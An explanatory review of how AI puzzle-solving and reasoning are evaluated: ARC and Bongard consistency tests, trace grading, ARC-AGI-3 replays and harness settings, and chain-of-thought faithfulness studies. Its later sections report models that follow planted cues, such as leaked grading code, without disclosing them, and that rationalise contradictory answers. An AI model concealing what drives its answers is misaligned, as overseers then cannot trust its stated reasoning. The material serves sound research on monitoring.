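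Much of the drop from one task to five follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that passes each of five independent tests 84% of the time will pass all five only 42% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did a little better than that. Every model beat the rate expected if its failures were independent, by 7 to 19 points on the public puzzles. Failures therefore tend to fall on the same puzzles, as one would expect if some puzzles are harder than others. The drop alone doesn't show that the models understood the puzzles they solved only superficially.

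For a fairer comparison, Beger and colleagues tested whether five different tasks expose more failures than one task repeated five times. They used GPT-5.4 and 20 puzzles that it had already passed on all five tasks. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five attempts at the same task. The researchers call this result the central practical argument for testing several uses of a rule, but the argument is weak because the difference is only just statistically significant, and without Constrained Generation the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

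### Inconsistent answers about the same rule

A model that passes all five tasks once may not pass them again. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 got ten new sets of questions about each of 20 puzzles that it had passed, and it failed at least one set for 15 of them. That number is high because each puzzle gave the model ten chances to fail. It passed 70% of the individual sets. If its failures had been spread evenly across the puzzles, it would have passed all ten sets for fewer than one puzzle in 20, but it did so for five.

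Much of the unreliability seems to come from the model, and the new questions may not be the main cause. The 25.5% failure rate above comes from repeating the tests with the same random seed, which should produce the same questions, and the rate with new questions was only slightly higher, at 30%. The comparison is rough because the experiment with new questions kept the model's original program instead of asking for another.

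PotARCin can also be used to compare a model's answers with the program the model wrote. Beger and colleagues selected cases in which the program was right on the demonstrations and the original test input, then ran it on the grids from Classification, Constrained Generation and Inversion. On the public puzzles, the program's output agreed with the model's answer on these grids 99.1% of the time when that answer was right and 21.1% of the time when it was wrong.

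The contrast largely follows by definition, because a program that is right for every input must agree with every right answer and disagree with every wrong one. The 21.1% is still informative because it is the share of wrong answers that followed from the model's own program, as they would if the model were consistently applying an unintended rule. In the other 79% of wrong answers, the model contradicted a rule it had written correctly.

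In the paper's counts, pooled over the five models, a model went wrong despite having written a correct program for 7% of the pairs in Classification, 16% of the attempts at Constrained Generation and 10% of those at Inversion. These are real inconsistencies, but milder than a reader might infer from "21.1% agreement". Each task also began in a new conversation, so the model couldn't consult its program. A slip in writing out a grid counted the same as a failure to apply the rule.

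The same comparison helps address the objection that a "false" example may be valid under a rule other than the designer's, since ARC demonstrations fit more than one rule. The human errors are the most likely to be valid in this way because they often come from a different reading of the demonstrations. They were also generally the hardest false examples for the models to reject. The models wrongly accepted 8% to 31% of them on the public puzzles and 47% to 71% on the new ones. But a model that was following another valid rule should have written that rule into its program, and the program's output would then match its judgement. On the public puzzles, the two matched in only 3% to 14% of the Classification errors, depending on the model, so alternative rules probably explain few of these errors. They may explain more of the Inversion errors, about half of which followed from the model's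 own program.

Two other limits could matter more. Beger and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money. With reasoning turned off, Claude's score on all five tasks fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, so more reasoning might well raise the scores above those in the table. The researchers also didn't give the five tasks to people. Calling a failure "Potemkin" is justified only if people who solve a puzzle can also use its rule in the other ways. That seems likely for Classification, but most people can't write a Python program.

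### Solving a Bongard problem and recognizing its concept

Bongard problems allow a similar comparison, and people have at least attempted the main task. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) gave the original 100 problems to eight models that accept images. In the main task, the models had to state the rule for each side. In a second, the researchers told them the two concepts and asked which one each of the 12 pictures showed. In a third, the models listed 20 possible rules and passed if the right one was among them.

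The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 44 problems in at least two of three attempts and listed the right rule for 72. But it passed all three tasks for only 14 of the 44 it solved.

Failures occurred in both directions. In problem 8, the shapes are on the right in one group of pictures and on the left in the other. No model found this rule in three attempts, although 18 of 20 people did. Yet every model could distinguish the two positions, sorting at least 94% of the pictures correctly when the researchers asked about left and right.

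The opposite failure, stating the right rule but not applying it correctly, is stranger. On Problem 18, which is about shapes that narrow to a neck, o1 stated the rule correctly in all three attempts but sorted only half of the pictures correctly, no better than chance. Wüst and colleagues suggest that a model may infer a likely rule from the pictures as a whole without applying it to each one. The model may also have remembered the answer, since the problems are more than 50 years old and their solutions are on the web.

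Problem 18 is an extreme case, and some of the gap is again due to arithmetic. A model that sorts each picture correctly 95% of the time will sort all 12 correctly in only 54% of problems.

In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can state a rule and still sort the pictures by some other feature. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn rules into programs and sorted the pictures with those programs, so that anyone could see how the rule led to the result. For "elongated" and "compact", for example, the program measures each shape, and an automatic search uses the example pictures to find the best cut-off.

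When Langenfeld and colleagues supplied the correct rule, the programs sorted 82.1% of new pictures correctly, compared with 83.5% when the model reasoned in words. Programs did better on spatial rules (79.2% against 74.4%) and worse on rules about number (75.6% against 87.8%). Counting in Bongard problems often means dividing each picture into parts in a different way, which is easy to describe but hard to code. A system that used programs where they worked and words elsewhere sorted 86.5% correctly. It also solved 51 of 99 problems from scratch, while the people in Wüst and colleagues' study solved an average of 47. Accepting only programs would make rules easier to check, but it would penalize solvers for rules they understand but can't put into code.

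## Grading the reasoning between puzzle and answer

A stated rule or program is the end product of a solver's work. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before giving its answer, may also show where the work went wrong. Evaluators can mark a trace step by step, as a maths teacher gives marks for working.

### Marking each step

The grader splits the trace into steps and compares them with a reference solution. Two scores then measure what is missing from the trace and what is wrong with it:

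$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{needed steps that appear in the trace}}{\text{all needed steps}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct steps in the trace}}{\text{all graded steps in the trace}}$$

Some researchers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Suppose the rule of a puzzle is to draw one yellow cell for each closed green outline:

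```
Test input                   Correct output

0 3 3 3 0 3 0 3 0 3 3 3      4 4
0 3 0 3 0 3 0 3 0 3 0 3
0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3
```

A model gives the right output after the reasoning in the second column:

| Needed step | Step in the model's trace | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| There are three green shapes. | There are three green shapes. | Yes |
| The middle one is open and the others are closed. | All three are closed. | No |
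| Each closed shape adds one yellow cell. | Each closed shape adds one yellow cell. | Yes |
| (none) | The first shape is only a sample and doesn't count. | No |
| The output is two yellow cells. | The output is two yellow cells. | Yes |

The model counted one closed shape too many and then left one out, so its two mistakes cancelled out and it gets full marks for output accuracy. Recall is 75% (3/4), precision is 60% (3/5), and F1 is 67%. If all three shapes really were closed, the same reasoning would give one cell too few.

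The last step counts as correct because it matches the reference, although the model reached it only through its mistakes. A stricter grader could reject any step that depends on an earlier error, which would lower precision to 40%.

*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) graded traces in this way on 837 questions about images. The questions range from logic and mathematics to everyday scenes, so only some resemble abstract puzzles. With help from GPT-4o, annotators listed the steps needed for each question, an average of 4.6. If they knew several ways to solve a question, they recorded each one, and recall was measured against the one the trace matched best. GPT-4o then marked the traces, and it could accept steps that weren't in the reference if they were logically sound or described the image accurately.

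GPT-4o's own traces had a precision of 85% and a recall of 51%, meaning that most of what it wrote was right but about half of the needed steps were missing. Recall was low partly because GPT-4o answered only 41% of the questions correctly, and the final answer counts as a needed step. A model can also carry out a step without writing it down. Every model in the breakdown by subject had its lowest F1 on the logic questions, where GPT-4o scored 27%, compared with 61% in mathematics.

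Two models trained to write long reasoning traces, QVQ and Virgo, answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-4o but had lower recall of the reference steps. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such models sometimes reach correct answers while skipping steps. They may be right, but the differences are only one or two points. GPT-4o also helped write the reference steps and graded the traces, and both roles could favour its own way of setting out a solution.

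Unintended rules are also a problem for reference steps. A trace based on the density rule from the ConceptARC study would have low recall unless an annotator had thought of that rule, yet all its steps could count as correct. Low recall with high precision may therefore mean that the solver used a different approach, and someone still has to judge whether that approach is good.

### Finding the first mistake

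An evaluator who only wants to know where the reasoning went wrong can look for the first wrong step. In *PRISM-Bench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this. They took 1,044 visual puzzles with worked solutions from an exercise book and had OpenAI's o3 rewrite each solution as numbered steps. o3 then inserted one of 24 types of error at a randomly chosen step and changed the later steps to fit. Annotators checked that the location of the first mistake was clear. Each model had to find that mistake and, in a separate test, solve the puzzle.

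SkyWork-R1V3-38B, an open model, found the most errors (62%). GPT-5 found 53%, and o3 found 48%, even though it had written the errors itself. GPT-5 was the best at solving the puzzles, scoring 38%, while the other 20 models scored between 21% and 29%.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that solving a puzzle and checking a solution are partly separate abilities. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the solving scores are so close together that luck probably decided much of the order. That would reduce the correlation even if both tests measured the same thing. Some of the inserted errors are also obvious without the picture. One is the claim that two creases in a sheet of paper can count as parallel because they cross the same general area. A model could reject that claim without understanding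 the puzzle, which may be how SkyWork found 62% of the errors while solving only 27% of the puzzles.

The test measures how well a model grades reasoning it didn't produce, but it is only weak evidence of how well the model itself reasons. The results still matter for step-level grading, because the graders are often models too. GPT-4o had an easier task in MME-CoT, where it could consult the reference steps. Without a reference, a grader that finds the first mistake only about half the time can't reliably judge an individual trace.

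### Misseeing and misreasoning

In the worked example, the model's first mistake was to identify an open shape as closed. An evaluator can check for this kind of mistake by asking a separate question about the picture, such as whether the middle shape is closed. If the model answers that question incorrectly, the evaluator can infer little about its reasoning from its failure on the puzzle. If the model answers correctly but still fails the puzzle, its reasoning is the more likely cause.

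In Wüst and colleagues' Bongard problem about left and right, for example, the models could evidently detect the difference but hadn't considered it as a possible rule. This inference isn't conclusive, though, because asking about the difference also directs the model's attention to it.

Graders can make the same distinction within a trace. Jiang and colleagues scored descriptions of the image separately from inferences. GPT-4o and a smaller model, LLaVA-CoT, described images about equally well, with 73% and 76% of their descriptions correct. But 81% of GPT-4o's inferences were correct, compared with 46% of LLaVA-CoT's. The models differed mainly in reasoning, which an overall score would not have shown.

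Their benchmark also has 293 perception questions that need little or no reasoning. Most models did worse on these when asked to work step by step. Qwen2-VL-72B, for example, fell from 75% to 69%. Asking a model to write out its reasoning can therefore make its perception less accurate, so the request itself may cause some of the mistakes in a trace.

Qian and colleagues sorted their inserted errors into types, including misperception and faulty deduction. GPT-5 found 54% of the misperceptions and 50% of the faulty deductions, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 42% and 67%. Idefics2-8B found 47% of the faulty deductions but at most 17% of any other type. Faulty deductions include wrong final conclusions, so a model that tends to pick the last step would find many of them without following the argument. Qwen's higher score on faulty deductions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at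 logic than at perception.

### Steps that are grids

In ARC, a step can be a grid instead of a sentence. *TraceViT* describes a small network that revises its output grid six times before submitting it. To train it, the researchers had GPT-5.5 break existing solution programs into single actions, each producing an intermediate grid. For the green-outline puzzle, one grid might have the first outline filled and the next have the first two filled. People reviewed the sequences to check that each step was one meaningful action. The network learned to produce these grids in order.

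Such sequences would make good reference steps, since a computer can compare grids cell by cell without anyone having to interpret a sentence. But the researchers used them only for training. They scored the network on its final grids and showed its intermediate grids for a few puzzles, but did not measure how often the intermediate grids were right. Grading the intermediate grids on the test puzzles would require new reference sequences, because the programs cover only training puzzles.

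The final scores are weak evidence that the network follows the steps it was taught. Training on the steps raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 from 63.9% to 65.5%, a gain of about six puzzles in 400, when the network also had a separate memory for the demonstrations and the objects in the grid. Without that memory, the same training lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 61.6%.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

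In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays a game, so every move is on record, whereas a static ARC puzzle leaves no record of how a solver worked unless the solver writes one. Each of the 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what these do or how to win. A game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would have to work out each game by trying things.

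The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level, the designers take roughly the median number of moves, *h*, among the people who completed it. A model that completes it in *a* moves gets

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap for models that are faster than people. If people need 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. The designers stop a run after five times the human number. Later levels count for more, with level 5 carrying five times the weight of level 1. In a five-level game, a model that completed level 1 at human speed, completed level 2 in twice as many moves and then got stuck would score (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 10%.

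Output accuracy on a grid puzzle gives the same credit to a solver that tried a million programs as to one that saw the rule at once. The score for the ARC-AGI-3 games penalizes trial and error in the game, but not thinking between moves. It doesn't show why a model needed so many moves or got stuck, and in the spring of 2026 it hardly distinguished one model from another. When the games came out in March, the best result in the designers' report, *ARC-AGI-3*, was 0.5%.

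### Reading 160 replays

On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays of its games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code then compared the models' reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings. The study describes three patterns of failure.

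The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus knew which key turned the container and which applied the paint, but it never combined them into a plan. In another game, it discovered that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was the wrong goal, and followed a progress bar that didn't exist.

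In the second pattern, the models mistook a new game for a familiar one. They compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and others, and wasted moves testing the comparison. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's suggestion in its trace that "the central object might be the ball".

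The third was to complete a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves, believing that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching and pushing shapes, but the first level was easy enough to complete anyway. Completing it this way is equivalent to producing a correct grid with an unintended rule. The trace showed that the success was partly luck, and Opus's failure on the second level confirmed this, as it kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and got nowhere.

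A second example fits this pattern less well, because Opus learned the game and then seemed to lose track of what it had learned. The game was about mirrored movement, and Opus understood the first level. On the second, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror axis could move, but then invented rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize also found a difference between the models that didn't show in their scores. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test. Its traces came from separate runs with instructions encouraging it to describe how it interpreted the game and what it might try next, which may well have led it to list more possibilities.

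The study gives examples but doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, or whether two readers would sort the replays the same way. Beger and colleagues' annotators sometimes disagreed even about short stated rules. The three patterns are useful hypotheses about what goes wrong, but nobody could use them to calculate how much better the models would do without one of them.

### When the test setup discards the reasoning

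OpenAI's researchers suspected another cause. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), they describe reading the replays of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Like ARC Prize, they found that the model looked confused, but they traced much of the confusion to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps its history.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Since a frame has 4,096 cells, the history could hold at most 42 frames.

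OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarized the history when it grew too long, instead of truncating it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

If the May tests had the same limit, Opus no longer had access to roughly the first 180 moves when it discovered the movable axis, and it might have drifted later because the harness had cut off that history. That is a guess, since OpenAI tested neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 in this way. Lost reasoning also can't explain every failure, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the human average with its memory intact, and losing earlier reasoning doesn't explain why a model would mistake a game for Breakout.

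ARC Prize used a plain harness to treat all models alike and to keep developers from building their own knowledge of the games into the software. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% either way. A harness that helps with some games but not others probably contains hints about the games it helps with. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different because it adds no information about any game.

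By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both kinds of setup. In its standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on hidden games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
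|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness, as one would expect if the model had to reconstruct its thoughts after each move. It made almost no difference with the adapter, although scores that close to 100% leave little room for improvement.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This makes it less clear why the adapter helps. If the model really did no private reasoning in that run, the adapter had none to preserve, and the gain must have come from the summaries or some other difference. Constantin also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on hidden games, because the first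 score comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the model had also become much better.

The gap persists in the results published on 4 December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

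The adapter gives the better comparison with human players, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness shows how well a model performs when it has to decide what to write down. But a low score or a muddled trace from the standard harness doesn't prove that the model can't understand the games.

The replays were useful evidence. OpenAI found the problem partly by reading them, and says that ARC Prize's analysis inspired it to look. But it was hard to get from a description of the failures to their cause, because a model that can't form a theory of the game and a model that keeps losing its theory may write much the same confused text. Changing the harness and rerunning the games distinguished the two, just as a perception question distinguishes misseeing from misreasoning. Other possible causes can be tested in a similar way. For instance, *Transforming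 Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes failures in ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning, whereas ARC Prize had cited the 97.1% result as evidence that models could read the grids well enough.

Traces from the strongest models may be harder to use. The reasoning the adapter preserves is hidden from outsiders, and ARC Prize calls it "opaque". Astra's notes to itself are visible, but they are written in its own shorthand. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an example that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and the position of a mechanism. ARC Prize sees the notes as a compact model of the game's rules. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is impressed but says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. Even a readable trace may not reflect the computation behind a move, and developers can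 change what models write by penalizing it in training.

### Traces as evidence of training

A trace can also contain signs of what a model learned before the test. In late 2025, ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles given as grids of numbers. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the model's trace included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model had used, unprompted, the colour names that ARC's software assigns to 3 and 6.

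This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a model that knew ARC's ten colour names but matched them to numbers at random would get both of these right only one time in 90. A model that had never seen ARC would have no reason to mention colours. The final grid contains only numbers, so it could not have revealed this.

The trace doesn't show what kind of exposure the model had. Its training might have included thousands of ARC puzzles, or some of the many papers and web pages that print the colour code. A trace without colour names wouldn't show that a model was new to ARC either, since a model can recognize a type of puzzle without naming its colours.

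## Testing whether an explanation reflects how the answer was reached

A model could solve the largest-shape puzzle by comparing colour numbers and then write "keep the largest shape", because people often describe such puzzles that way. A grader would accept the rule. The explanation would be plausible, meaning it convinces a reader, but not faithful, because it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

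*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people who judge explanations can only measure plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The paper also advises against comparing explanations with reference answers written by people, because those show how the model ought to reason. By this standard, sorting ConceptARC rules into intended and unintended ones doesn't measure faithfulness. It shows that 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but not that o3 used those rules to reach its answers.

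An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it, even though the highlighted text had no influence on the answer.

Some researchers don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation must leave something out. They ask instead whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose. An explanation of a grid puzzle answer might be faithful enough if the rule it states includes the feature that decided the answer.

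### Rules that match the grid

Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule described the grid it had drawn, whether or not the grid was correct. These are the shares that matched, with Python available:

| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 93.6% |

The figures leave out answers with a missing or malformed grid or an unclear rule. The researchers conclude that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

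The study measured whether the model's stated rule matched its output grid. This is a test of consistency, which is weaker than faithfulness. The model wrote both the rule and the grid in one answer, after a long reasoning trace. The prompt asked for the rule first, so the model may have used it to draw the grid. But it may also have settled on the grid during its reasoning and then written a rule to fit, which would match just as well. A match also doesn't show which rule the model used when two rules give the same grid, as "largest shape" and "highest colour number" do.

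Wrong grids are more informative than correct ones. With text input, o3 gave 61 answers in which the grid was wrong and the stated rule was unintended but fitted the demonstrations. The rule and grid didn't match in only about nine of its text answers, so most of the 61 wrong grids probably matched the stated rule. To invent such a rule afterwards, o3 would have had to find one that fitted every demonstration and also produced that particular wrong grid. It seems more likely that o3 found the rule first and followed it.

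An odd stated rule is also more likely than a sensible one to be the rule the model used. An explanation invented to please the reader would presumably be "keep the largest shape", not "keep the highest colour number". If the stated rules are sometimes unfaithful, it is more likely that a model used colour numbers and reported a more natural rule than the reverse. In that case, the 27% figure would understate how often o3 relied on unintended rules.

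Consistency may also depend on whether the model writes the rule and the grid together. When PotARCin put the tasks in separate conversations, models often contradicted programs they had written correctly.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by influencing the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions that influence. Turpin and colleagues did this in the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it.

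Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. It then gets the same question with a cue that points to a different option. If it switches to that option, a second model reads the trace and decides whether it mentions the cue and relies on it. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a rerun of the test on newer models, lists the six cues:

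- the user's own opinion
- an earlier reply in which the model supposedly chose that option
- a black square that marks the chosen option in ten worked examples and then in the real question
- metadata that includes an answer
- leaked code for marking the question
- a message giving the answer and saying that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system

Some switches to the cued option would happen even without the cue. Suppose a model changes its answer on 60 of 100 four-option questions, moving to the cued option 40 times and to each of the other two 10 times. About 10 of the 40 switches are probably due to chance, so the trace had no influence from the cue to report in those cases. Anthropic's measure makes a similar correction.

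*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 39% of the time in Anthropic's study. Anthropic later stated in its system cards that the test had stopped working because its newer models hardly used the cues. But in the rerun, all thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong cues. When the black square marked a wrong option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it on 24% of questions. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues fairly often and rarely mentioned them, but they only show a summary of their reasoning, which may have left the cue out.

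All thirty models were also less likely to report relying on a cue when it pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to a wrong one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without help. This matters for ARC because a shortcut that leads to a correct grid is like a cue that points to the right answer. Few questions had correct cues, though, because the test could only use questions the model had first got wrong.

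A grid puzzle would make some unfaithful explanations easier to catch. If a file comment in the prompt gave a wrong output grid and the model copied it, the model would struggle to state a rule that fitted both the demonstrations and its answer. But if the comment gave the correct grid, the model could copy it and state the intended rule, and nothing in the answer would look wrong.

The results depend heavily on how the traces are judged. The rerun did not reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the model's traces far more faithful than Anthropic had reported, while the older Claude 3 Opus came close to the published figure on the same traces. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two methods also disagreed, with one rating 69.7% of cases faithful and the other 82.6%.

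*Lie to Me* also compared the trace with the answer that follows it:

| Model | Mentioned the cue in the trace | Mentioned the cue in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three are the extreme cases, but they suggest a possible problem with the ConceptARC study, which took its rules from the answers. A model may leave out of its answer something that its trace would have revealed. The comparison isn't exact, because the ConceptARC prompt asked for a rule, whereas nobody had asked these models to list what influenced them.

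A trace that doesn't mention a cue may still be faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that it may just be incomplete. When models had more room to reason, they mentioned the cue much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful traces were faithful by other measures. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out the cue because sentences in a trace usually help them work something out, and naming the cue may not. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models didn't follow the cue and kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many didn't mention the cue even then.

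### Cues in images

For puzzles given as pictures, the relevant cues are visual. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models rarely mentioned subtle cues in images but mentioned explicit cues in text more often. They also found traces in which the model reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to a different answer, which could be a sign of a hidden influence.

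Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked small open models about the colours of polygons and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer. They used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right without the marks. With the marks, it gave the endorsed wrong answer for 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation described the purple polygon as red without mentioning the marks.

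The researchers then added a written suggestion of the same wrong answer. The model now followed the cues in 49 scenes and mentioned no cue in only six of them. Judged by disclosure alone, it had improved, although it was making more mistakes. Of the 49 explanations, 35 were incomplete because they mentioned the text but not the marks. In a comparison on 40 scenes, asking the model to give visual evidence and mention any cues reduced the number of wrong answers that left the cues unmentioned from six to none, but the model still got 39 scenes wrong.

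Models differed a lot. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, gave the answer the marks indicated in only eight of 48 scenes and mentioned the marks in 32. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that didn't mention the marks noticed them and left them out or never identified them as marks. Either way, if the rule a model gives for a picture puzzle doesn't mention a visual feature, that is weak evidence that the feature didn't affect its answer.

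### Cutting and altering the trace

A reasoning trace that the model doesn't use can't explain its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model used its traces by cutting them short after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. If the answer was already the same as the one given after the full trace, the remaining sentences had made no difference to it.

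Having the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Writing a trace also raised accuracy on algebra from 28% to 43%, while on the easier science questions the model scored 96% with or without one.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the trace and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. Its answer therefore depended on the trace.

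The same test would work on a grid puzzle. An evaluator could cut the trace just before the model first states a rule and ask for the grid. If the model draws the same grid as it does after the full trace, the sentences that state the rule did not produce it. The evaluator could also change "the bottom shape is open" to "the bottom shape is closed" in the trace and see whether the model fills that shape.

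Faithfulness requires more than an answer that depends on the reasoning trace. A trace can determine the answer yet omit a cue that influenced it. A model may also reach its answer before writing anything and then describe its method accurately, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. The model they tested is old, and outsiders can't repeat the test on the strongest current models because their full traces are hidden.

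The reasoning traces of some newer models include visual information, such as references to parts of the image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that corrupting this information barely changed the answers, whereas altering the text changed them significantly. So even when a trace refers to the right part of a puzzle, the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

### Contradictions without a cue

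Planted cues are artificial, and a model might explain itself more faithfully on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for contradictions in models' answers to 4,834 pairs of questions written for the study. Each pair had the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times.

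Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, almost always answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no 63% of the time. In the trace the researchers show, it no longer used the hemisphere argument and instead said that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

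The researchers flagged a pair if the model answered one version correctly much more often than the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

Those low rates don't prove that the better models' traces are faithful, because a model can be consistently wrong about its own reasons. The researchers call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Even a flagged pair may not show unfaithfulness, because the new wording could have led the model to recall different facts. For grid puzzles, an evaluator could give the model a puzzle and its mirror image. If the stated rule doesn't mention left or right, the second answer should be the mirror image of the first.

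### When the model needs the trace

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied to the cue studies in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR points out that the usual cues are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. If a model has to work out what a cue means, that work should appear in the trace.

METR gave three models mathematics questions that they couldn't solve and whose whole-number answers they couldn't easily guess. Each question came with one of 131 kinds of cue. Some cues gave the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, such as a note in a software project that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR estimated how well each model could interpret each cue without a reasoning trace, and used a special prompt to make the models follow the cues.

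METR found only three plausibly unfaithful runs among the 21,272 in which the model needed the trace in order to use the cue. It used a relaxed standard, which a trace passes if it either mentions the cue or shows every major step of working it out. A trace in which the model calculates 7 + 8 × 2 but attributes the numbers to a dream would pass. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the cue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the cues were complex.

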